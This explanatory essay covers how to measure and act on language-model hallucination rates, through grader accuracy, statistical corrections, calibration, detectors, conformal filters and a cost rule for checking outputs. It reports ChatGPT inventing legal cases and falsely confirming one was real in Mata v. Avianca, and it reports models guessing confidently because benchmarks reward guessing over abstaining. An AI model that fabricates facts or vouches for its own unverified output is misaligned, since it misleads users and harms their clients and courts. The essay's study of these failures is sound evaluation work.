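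- *Unwanted*: it contradicts the article, or it adds something that is neither in the article nor true.
- *Benign*: it isn't in the article, but it is true or sensible enough for a reader to accept. The River Sorrel in the footbridge summary would qualify.
- *Questionable*: whether it is a hallucination depends on whom one asks.

The choice of which labels to count changes both the rates and the order of the models.

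| Share of summaries containing | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted content | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| Unwanted or questionable content | 52% | 54% | 62% |
| Unwanted, questionable or benign content | 66% | 62% | 84% |

When benign additions are counted as hallucinations, GPT-3.5 Turbo replaces GPT-4o as the model with the lowest rate of the ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth place to joint seventh because it often added benign details. The models are old, and all the rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose articles with summaries on which several automatic detectors had disagreed. The rates therefore don't show how often these models hallucinated in ordinary summaries.

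Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were either clearly faithful or clearly not, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. Both figures measure agreement after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. When they worked alone, it was sometimes as low as 0.

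### What HHEM and FaithJudge miss

An agreement rate can also make a useless grader look good. If 5% of claims are wrong, a grader that never flags anything will agree with a perfect human checker 95% of the time. Two measures avoid this problem. *Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that a grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct items that it leaves unflagged. The grader in this example has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. The average of the two measures is called balanced accuracy, and a coin toss would score 50% on it.

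In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the version of HHEM that Vectara's leaderboard used at the time. Several of them work for Vectara, so they had little reason to understate HHEM's accuracy. On four sets of summaries that people had labelled, its balanced accuracy was 77%, 69%, 64% and 53%. The lowest score, on FaithBench, is partly a result of selection, because Bao and colleagues picked the articles using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. The highest is on summaries by pre-ChatGPT models, whose mistakes may be easier to detect. GPT-4o, a much larger model, was more accurate but still averaged only 77% across the four sets with its best prompt, compared with 66% for HHEM.

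FaithJudge, which uses OpenAI's o3-mini-high as its grader, does better. When grading a FaithBench summary, the grader also receives nine other summaries of the same article, with people's annotations. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content, a sensitivity of 81%, and left 176 of the 203 consistent ones unflagged, a specificity of 87%. These figures exclude the borderline summaries, which it classified much less reliably. The method requires people to have annotated several summaries of each article, so a company could not simply use it on a new document.

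Better grading also changed the ranking of models. The ten models in FaithBench form 45 pairs, and Vectara's leaderboard ranked 16 of those pairs in the opposite order from the human labels. FaithJudge reversed six, though it had the advantage of annotations for the same articles. Even so, 16 reversals is a lot for a list that people use to choose between models.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested popular hallucination detectors on answers based on retrieved documents and found ample room for improvement. An ordinary language model used as a grader was competitive with the specialised methods.

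### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are known, anyone can correct a rate for its mistakes. The grader flags some of the real errors and some of the correct items, so the observed rate is:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

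Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers use it for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to accuracy scores from language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates, like the one here.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% flags 5% of responses. The true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. In 1,000 responses, the numbers would be roughly:

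| | Contains an error | Contains no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 | 29 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flags are false, although the grader wrongly flags only 3% of the correct responses. There are so many more correct responses than wrong ones that this 3% produces more flags than the real errors do.

The same grader has a different effect at other rates:

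| True rate | Rate the grader would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 4.5% |
| 13% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 41.5% |

With this grader, a perfect model would appear to hallucinate 3% of the time. If a developer halved its model's true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall by only about a sixth. When the true rate is above 13%, the grader's missed errors outnumber its false flags, so the reported rate is too low.

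Wrong answer keys have the same effect as false flags. About 3% of the answers in SimpleQA's key are wrong, which hardly matters for a model that gets half the questions wrong. A faulty key would matter much more for Gemini 4 Argon, which gets only about 2 in 100 AA-Omniscience questions wrong. If 1 in 100 reference answers were wrong and Argon answered those questions correctly, half of its apparent errors would be errors in the key.

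#### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the grader is as accurate on the test as it was when its accuracy was measured. FaithJudge shows how this assumption can fail. With a specificity of 87%, it would flag about 13% of responses from a model that never hallucinated. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 6.3% on FaithJudge's leaderboard, which the formula would correct to −10%, an impossible rate. This is probably because the 87% was measured on FaithBench's unusually difficult summaries, and FaithJudge wrongly flags a smaller share of responses on the leaderboard's other material.

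Estimates of a grader's accuracy may also be too imprecise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. People had labelled 164 pairs, and GPT-5.4 was right on 91 of the 94 that weren't similar, a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers used that figure to correct results for 65,704 pairs, stating their assumption that it applied to all of them. But with only 94 pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. If a hallucination grader had the same uncertainty and flagged 5% of responses, false flags could account for anywhere from about a fifth of that rate to all of it.

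*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula is also unstable if the grader is poor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the denominator is 0.10, so a chance difference of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

Lee and colleagues show how to calculate a range of plausible results that accounts for uncertainty about the grader. In one of their examples, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Even with unlimited test questions, people would have to label about 200 answers to narrow the range to ten percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then using the results to decide which kind to label next. When hallucinations are rare, most of the labeling should usually go to correct answers, because correct answers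 wrongly flagged as hallucinations distort the estimate most.

### How many answers a test needs

Even with a perfect grader, a different sample of questions would give a slightly different rate. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. In the trial imagined earlier, the solicitor found errors in 6 of 50 lease summaries, which gives an estimate of 12% and a 95% interval from about 6% to 24%.

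For large samples with a reasonable number of errors, the interval extends on each side of the observed rate *p* by about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of items the tester divides by, which may be smaller than the number of questions. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, but Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of about 57% is based only on the roughly 630 it did not answer correctly. The interval extends about four percentage points each way, so chance could explain why GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is higher, at 59%.

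Counting claims can make a sample seem larger than it is. HalluHard's 1,500 claims per subject come from 100 conversations, and errors in the same conversation often depend on each other. At a rate of 30%, the interval extends about 2 points each way if every claim is independent, and about 9 points if all the claims in a conversation are right or wrong together. The true width is somewhere in between, and a tester can estimate it by repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random from the results and recalculating the rate. The study of comments on scientific papers did this with whole papers.

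#### When a test finds no errors

The formula above doesn't work when a test finds no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 0%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 error-free trials are reasonable evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but they don't rule out a rate of 0.9%.

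Under the *rule of three*, after *n* trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the solicitor had found no errors in her 50 summaries, the rate could be as high as about 6%. She would need 3,000 summaries without an error to show that it was below 0.1%.

#### Telling 1% from 2%

Comparing two low rates takes even more data. If one model has a true rate of 1% and another has 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With 300 from each, the tester would expect three errors from one model and six from the other, a gap that often arises by chance between two equally good models. Testing both models on the same documents can reduce the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. Checking whether a single model's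 rate is 2% rather than an acceptable 1% takes about 1,000 responses.

Vectara's old set of about 1,000 documents was therefore too small to rank models with rates near 1%. On its new set of 7,731 articles, the sampling error for a rate of 3.3% is about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. A larger set doesn't make HHEM more accurate, though. If HHEM wrongly flags 2% of faithful summaries, adding articles won't lower that rate.

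The solicitor is unlikely to have 2,300 leases to check. With 50, she can't tell whether a model's rate is 1% or 2%, but she can tell 2% from 20%, because she would expect one faulty summary at 2% and ten at 20%.

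## Why a low average does not clear a single answer

Suppose the solicitor runs a trial large enough to establish that 1% of her model's summaries contain an error. A new summary arrives, and she has to decide whether to send it to a client without comparing it with the lease. The first half of the argument for checking everything has two premises:

1. The model's error rate is above zero and will stay there.
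2. Nothing marks the errors, so a user can't tell which answers are wrong without checking them.

The conclusion is that nobody knows that any particular unchecked answer is correct.

That follows if "knows" means "is certain", but at a rate of 1%, the new summary is still probably right. Concluding that the solicitor has to check it would take another premise about the consequences of an error. The original two premises are also true of textbooks and trainees, and people rely on both every day.

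An average error rate can be a poor guide to a single answer. Suppose an AI summarizes a set of leases, of which 90% are routine and 10% are unusual. If errors appear in 0.1% of the summaries of routine leases and 9.1% of the summaries of unusual ones, the overall rate is 1%, but the summary of an unusual lease has about a one in eleven chance of containing an error.

### Whether the rate has to stay above zero

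*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors. It analyses a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Their main idea is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement as true if the probability is above a cut-off, which is one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. A falsehood above the cut-off is a sorting error, and the model will also write that falsehood at least as often as the cut-off implies. Since falsehoods fill only half the test, each one that the model wrongly accepts counts at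 least twice as much in its writing as in its test result. A similar calculation covers the true statements it rejects, and the result is:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − two corrections

The first correction is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The second is small when the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. Ordinary training on text pushes a base model towards calibration.

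Some facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so if the training text never mentions the date, a model can't tell it from any other. To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species that appear only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be species missing from the log. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples and a calibrated model, the corrections in their formula lower that figure by only about one percentage point. Capital cities appear many times in the training text, so the formula gives no reason to expect errors about them.

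The proof assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, and real text would probably lead to more errors. But it applies to base models, and people mostly use models that have had further training. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. As long as the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain.

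#### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

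*Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and abstaining earns zero. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If the model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. If it is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer.

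Instructions like these can greatly change a model's error rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions without a scoring rule. It got 16% right and 21% wrong and declined the rest. When they told it that only correct answers earned credit, it got 22% right and 77% wrong.

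Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero when told that a wrong answer would lose them three or nine points. Each would have done better by declining every question. Letting a model abstain helps only if it has some sign that it might be wrong, and it may have none when it repeats a popular misconception from its training text.

So the proof doesn't establish that the rate will stay above zero in a system that can abstain. But the argument only requires that nobody has shown the rate to be zero, and nobody has shown this for any general-purpose model. A test could hardly show it, because by the rule of three, even a long run without errors is consistent with a small error rate.

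### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

The second premise, that nothing marks the errors, is too strong, because several signals can separate riskier answers from safer ones. The evidence supports a narrower premise, that no available signal picks out every wrong answer.

The easiest signal to get is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions required careful arithmetic or the exact words of a well-known book. Others were about practically unknowable details, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

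The score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A stated probability of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said 25% would average 0.1875. The best models' estimates were informative. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. But five of the 15 models gave misleading estimates and did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

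Good calibration on one test may not carry over to another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 102 chart-reading tasks:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best-calibrated models on ConfidenceBench, was as confident here as GPT-5.6 Sol but wrong five times as often.

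A model's stated confidence can help a reader decide what to check first, even when it is too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it settled than to the others. A reader with time for ten checks could check the ten answers with the lowest stated confidence, without trusting the percentages themselves.

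Models may also contain better estimates of their accuracy than the ones they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity holds a well-calibrated signal of its accuracy, but that the confidence it states is almost unrelated to that signal. The researchers improved the stated confidence by adjusting the internal activity. The solicitor can't do this with a commercial model, but its developer could.

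### Asking the same model again

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The three different answers show that the model was guessing, but a user who saw only one would have had no warning.

Their 2026 paper turns this into a simple filter. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. These are the results on SimpleQA, without any stated penalty:

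| Model | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with filter | Right, one answer | Right, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

The filter removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models. It also removed some correct answers, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would have a reason not to use it. Even with the filter, about a quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong.

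Agreement was much less informative on harder questions. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students collected 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family. One question set, GPQA Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Its majority answers were wrong on 52% of all the questions, so high agreement was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right.

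Other models did better. In a smaller test of 48 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's majority answer was wrong 37% of the time overall but 20% of the time when its answers mostly agreed. For the larger Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 42% and 36%. Opus answered more consistently than Sonnet but was less accurate on these questions.

The difference between SimpleQA and GPQA probably comes from the kind of error. A model's guesses vary when it lacks a fact, as they did with the birthdays, but it repeats the same error every time when it has learned a misconception or makes a consistent reasoning mistake. Multiple choice also makes agreement easier, partly because models tend to pick some positions in the list more than others. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer for only 56% of the questions.

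### Asking a different model

A second model's opinion can be less independent than it seems, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 2% of answers wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.04% of questions, or 4 in 10,000. But if the second model repeats half of the first one's wrong answers, it will confirm a wrong answer on 1% of questions, or 100 in 10,000. Asking the second model has then halved the risk of accepting a wrong answer, though the user may think it has almost eliminated that risk.

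Models repeat each other's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, did so on more than 99% of such questions, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models tended to have more errors in common, so choosing two excellent models doesn't prevent this. Ding found a smaller overlap between companies. Of the 14 GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10, compared with about five expected by chance. Likely causes include similar training text, common misconceptions and faulty questions.

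Asking several models the same question doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A lawyer can also use second opinions to decide which answers to check, without taking a vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so a lawyer who looked up every question on which the models disagreed would have missed very few errors. She might also have had to look up many correct answers. Disagreement is a good reason to check an answer, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, especially on a point that many people get wrong.

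### Detectors as a screen

Automatic detectors are meant to flag suspect answers before anyone relies on them. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds. Some use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, on the theory that a low probability suggests a guess. Others measure how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, compare the answer with retrieved documents, or look for warning signs in the model's internal activity.

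Zeng and colleagues point out that most detectors suit only one kind of error. On one instruction-following benchmark, they attribute 89% of the 3,499 errors to faulty reasoning and 11% to wrong or missing facts. A detector that looks for knowledge gaps could miss most of those errors.

Even an imperfect detector can be useful. Suppose a model gets 2% of 10,000 answers wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the correct ones unflagged (its specificity).

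| | Wrong | Correct | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 | 25% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 | 0.4% |

Someone who checks only the 650 flagged answers can find 160 of the 200 errors. Checking 650 answers at random would find about 13. Three quarters of the flagged answers are correct, so they need to be checked before anyone discards them.

The unflagged answers are safer than before, but 40 of them are wrong, and nothing shows which. The 0.4% also depends on the original error rate. If the model got 10% of answers wrong, the same detector would leave errors in 2.3% of the unflagged ones.

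A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% are also generous figures for current detectors. Vectara's HHEM averaged 66% balanced accuracy in the tests described earlier. If a detector's sensitivity and specificity were both 66%, it would flag more than a third of all answers for the user to check, and the error rate among the rest would fall only from 2% to about 1%.

Missed errors are unlikely to be a random sample of all errors. A detector that relies on signs of uncertainty will tend to miss the errors the model makes confidently. A reader who judges by tone may well miss the same ones.

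### Conformal methods and what they guarantee

Conformal methods come closest to answering the premise that nothing marks the errors, because they let a user choose an acceptable error rate in advance. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) sets out a version that Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, which deletes doubtful claims from a response. With 99 past responses and a target of 90%, it works like this:

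1. Someone labels every claim in the 99 responses as true or false.
2. A scoring program gives each claim a score for how likely it is to be true.
3. For each response, the method finds the lowest cut-off at which all the claims that remain are true.
4. It puts the 99 cut-offs in order, from lowest to highest, and selects the 90th.
5. In each new response, it deletes the claims that score below the selected cut-off.

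A new response also has a lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims. If the response is of the same kind as the 99, that cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among theirs. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the selected cut-off, so the method has at least a 90% chance of removing every false claim. The scoring program doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold, but with a bad one the method will delete many more true claims.

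The drawback is that the method can meet its target by deleting everything, since an empty response contains no errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested it on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, and found that at high targets it often left too little text to be useful. High targets also need a lot of labelled data. With fewer than 999 labelled responses, the method would have to delete everything to meet a 99.9% target. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a newer approach that favours high-confidence responses from the start instead of cutting claims out afterwards. This approach stayed close to the target and kept responses more useful, especially when their claims depended on one another.

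#### Why the guarantee is still an average

A 90% guarantee is an average over all the new responses, so it can hide the same differences as a hallucination rate. Suppose 80% of a user's questions are about familiar topics, where 97% of the filtered responses are free of errors, and 20% are about obscure ones, where only 62% are. The overall figure is the promised 90%, but more than a third of the responses on obscure topics contain an error. Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to give guarantees for separate groups of questions. That helps if the user can say in advance which groups matter, but each group's guarantee is still an average.

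The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) lists it as the method's basic assumption. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when new questions came from a different source or when the researchers added distracting material. A cut-off set on news summaries may therefore be too low for leases, and the filtered summary would not show the problem.

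A reliability measurement may not hold, even on the same questions, if someone changes the model's settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four sets of questions, varying the randomness of the models' output and the numerical precision at which they ran. Tests at the original settings substantially overstated the models' reliability after such a change. A provider could make one of these changes without telling its customers.

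The solicitor could meet the condition fairly well by labelling the claims in 99 summaries of her own recent leases and keeping the model and its settings fixed. With a 90% target, up to one in ten of her filtered summaries could still contain a false claim. The filter only deletes text, so it can't restore a break clause that the model left out.

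## When the cost of an error justifies checking every output

Up to one in ten of the solicitor's filtered summaries may contain a false claim, and she can't tell which. That alone doesn't oblige her to check them all, since she might reasonably decide that an occasional mistake costs less than rereading every lease. To get from "no unchecked answer is known to be correct" to "check every output", the argument needs one more premise. It comes in two versions:

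- *The cost premise*: an undetected error costs more than checking does.
- *The duty premise*: the user owes someone a check, whatever it costs.

Checking an output here means comparing its claims with sources independent of the model. Rereading it to see whether it sounds right doesn't count.

### Comparing the cost of a check with the cost of an error

On the cost premise, a check is worth making when:

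error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss from an undetected error > cost of the check

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain an error, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check costs $10 in someone's time. Checking 1,000 outputs costs $10,000 and catches 8 of the 10 errors, or $1,250 for each error caught. Checking every output is therefore worth the money if an undetected error would cost more than $1,250. The table shows the threshold for other error rates and costs per check, still assuming that a check catches 80% of errors.

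| Error rate | $1 check | $10 check | $100 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $125 | $1,250 |
| 1% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |

Each time the error rate falls tenfold, an error must cost ten times as much to justify a check, so the fact that errors are costly doesn't mean that any rate above zero requires one. At an error rate of 0.1%, spending $10 per check to prevent a $5,000 loss wastes money. But if an error could cost a million dollars, the same rate would justify spending up to $800 per check.

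The error rate in the rule is the share of the user's own outputs that contain a costly error, and few published figures measure that. Claude Fable 5.2's 57% on AA-Omniscience would be the wrong figure even for a user who asks similar questions, because the model answers only about 12% of the benchmark's questions incorrectly. If some errors are much more serious than others, the user can multiply the three terms for each kind of error and add the results.

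A rough estimate of the error rate is often good enough. The solicitor found errors in 12% of her summaries, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. If comparing a summary with its lease costs $50, the threshold is about $520, with a range of $260 to $1,040. A missed break clause that costs a client $10,000 is far above even the top of that range.

Under this rule, checking can also be worthwhile for some outputs and not others. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 leases were routine, with errors in 0.1% of their summaries, and 10 were unusual, with errors in 9.1%. At $50 a check and $10,000 an error, checking all 100 summaries costs $5,000 and prevents an average of $8,000 in losses. Most of that benefit comes from the ten unusual leases, where checking costs $500 and prevents an average of $7,280 in losses. Checking the 90 routine ones costs $4,500, which is more than the average of $720 in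 losses it prevents.

In April 2026, tedsanders, a user of the discussion site Hacker News, offered a looser rule in a thread about the launch of GPT-5.5, where the same user wrote "I work at OpenAI". Someone had complained that the model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 86%. In a reply offering "a few biased defenses", tedsanders argued that rates of 30% and 70% call for the same precaution, because anyone whose model errs more than 1% of the time should check "anything important".

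That is different from checking everything, because it leaves out whatever isn't important, and it is mostly consistent with the cost rule. If a $10 check catches 80% of errors, it is worth doing when an error would cost more than $42 at an error rate of 30%, or more than $18 at 70%, so at either rate it makes sense to check anything that matters. The lower rate still helps, because 6% of outputs are wrong after checking instead of 14%. Even 1% isn't a safe level, because when an error costs $100,000, the same check is worth doing at any rate above 1 in 8,000.

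### What volume changes

The number of AI-written letters sent doesn't affect how costly an error must be to justify checking them all. At an error rate of 0.5%, a company that sends 10,000 letters will send about 50 that are wrong. If a $10 check catches 80% of errors, checking every letter would cost the company $100,000 and catch about 40 errors, so it is worth doing only if an error would cost more than $2,500. The same threshold applies to someone who sends ten letters, even though they have only about a 5% chance of sending a wrong one.

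If the company sends 50 wrong letters, it may attract a regulator who would have ignored one, and the total loss would then be more than 50 times the loss from a single letter. But a large company can absorb a loss that would bankrupt a one-person business. The rule is based only on average losses, so someone who couldn't survive one bad error should check more than the rule implies, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

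### Human work and sampling

People make mistakes too, and organisations often check only a sample of their work. In the study of dictated medical notes, 7.8% of the notes still contained a clinically significant error after a physician had signed them. If any error rate above zero required checking every output, we would also have to check every letter a colleague writes.

This objection defeats the bare claim that any rate above zero is too high, but a model's work may still need more checking than a colleague's. A colleague who is unsure can say so, and ten colleagues are unlikely to misread a clause in the same way, whereas one model may repeat a misreading in every document. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the AI rules in New York's courts, Williams (2026) reports testimony from a representative of pro bono organisations that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and that people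 see them as more reliable. If so, reviewers may check a model's work less carefully than a colleague's, even though it needs more checking.

A fair test would compare a junior lawyer's draft with a model's draft after both had received the review a junior's work usually gets. Lawyers have little evidence of this kind. Williams describes a legal aid organisation's general counsel who wanted to know how well AI could handle tasks such as client intake and had to draw on data from medicine.

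Sampling helps estimate how many errors there are, but it removes few of them. If the company checks 600 of its 10,000 letters at random, it will catch two or three of the 50 errors. It can do much better if the errors cluster. Suppose there are 20 types of letter, with 500 of each, and all 50 errors are in one type because the model misreads a standard clause. If the company checks 30 letters of each type, it has about a 92% chance of catching at least one error. If it does, it can check the other 470 letters of that type. The checks would then cost $10,700 in total and catch about 40 errors, as many as the company would catch by checking every letter for $100,000.

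Summaries that one model writes from similar leases, with the same prompt, are alike enough to have an error rate, which the solicitor's trial estimated. Williams doubts that sampling suits generated documents at all. Lawyers can measure the accuracy of software that sorts a lawsuit's documents by relevance because the set of documents is fixed. Williams argues that each generated document is a particular piece of writing, so a judgment about one doesn't generalise to others. That is too strong for the lease summaries, but Williams is right that no sample can show that the particular brief a lawyer is about to file is free of errors.

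### Outputs that need less checking

Some errors cost almost nothing, such as a wrong date in a list of ideas that nobody will use. Others show up before they do any harm, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Suppose 95% of the errors in a model's code show up when the programmer runs it. Only the remaining 5% can cause an undetected loss, so the threshold for a separate check rises from $1,250 to $25,000. This higher threshold applies only if the programmer runs the code, and a program can run without an error message while applying the wrong tax rate.

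An organisation can use the cost rule to set levels of review. The figures in this table are invented, and each check again catches 80% of errors.

| Output | Error rate | Cost of a check | Checking pays above | Likely loss | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal list of files to read first | 5% | $5 | $125 | $20 | None |
| 10,000 appointment reminders | 0.5% | $2 | $500 | $40 | Sample |
| Lease summary for a client | 12% | $50 | $521 | $10,000 | Every one |
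| Case citation in a court filing | 1% | $5 | $625 | $10,000 | Every one |

The same approach works within a document. A wrong break date can cost a tenant far more than a wrong description of the car park, so the solicitor could check every date and sum of money and only skim the rest. Any such system is weakest when people reuse text. The internal list didn't need checking for its original use, but it does if a colleague pastes it into a letter to a client.

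### When a user has a duty to check

The person who saves $10 by skipping a check often doesn't bear the loss from an error. Someone who counts only their own losses will then check too little, which is one reason to impose a duty to check.

The best-known example is a New York lawsuit against an airline over a knee injury. The plaintiff's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases that supported his argument, and it made some up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document after reviewing it only for style, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years. Judge P. Kevin Castel penalised both lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). He wrote that the other side had spent time and money exposing the fake cases, the court had lost time, and the client may have lost the chance to make arguments based on real ones. Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme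 Court repeated the point about wasted time and money in January 2026, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Schwartz had tried to check one of the cases, *Varghese*. He asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was, but asking a model about its own output doesn't verify it. He also searched for the full text of the case and couldn't find it. That search would have caught the error if he had acted on the result, but he testified that he hadn't believed ChatGPT could invent a case, and the lawyers went on to submit a supposed excerpt from *Varghese* to the court.

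Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool", but that lawyers have to ensure their filings are accurate. He applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who presents a document to a court certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An incorrect statement of law isn't enough for a penalty under this rule. Because the court had raised the issue itself, Castel also had to find bad faith, and he did so largely because the lawyers had misled the court and kept defending the cases. He noted that the situation would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after the other side's first challenge.

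#### What the rules cover

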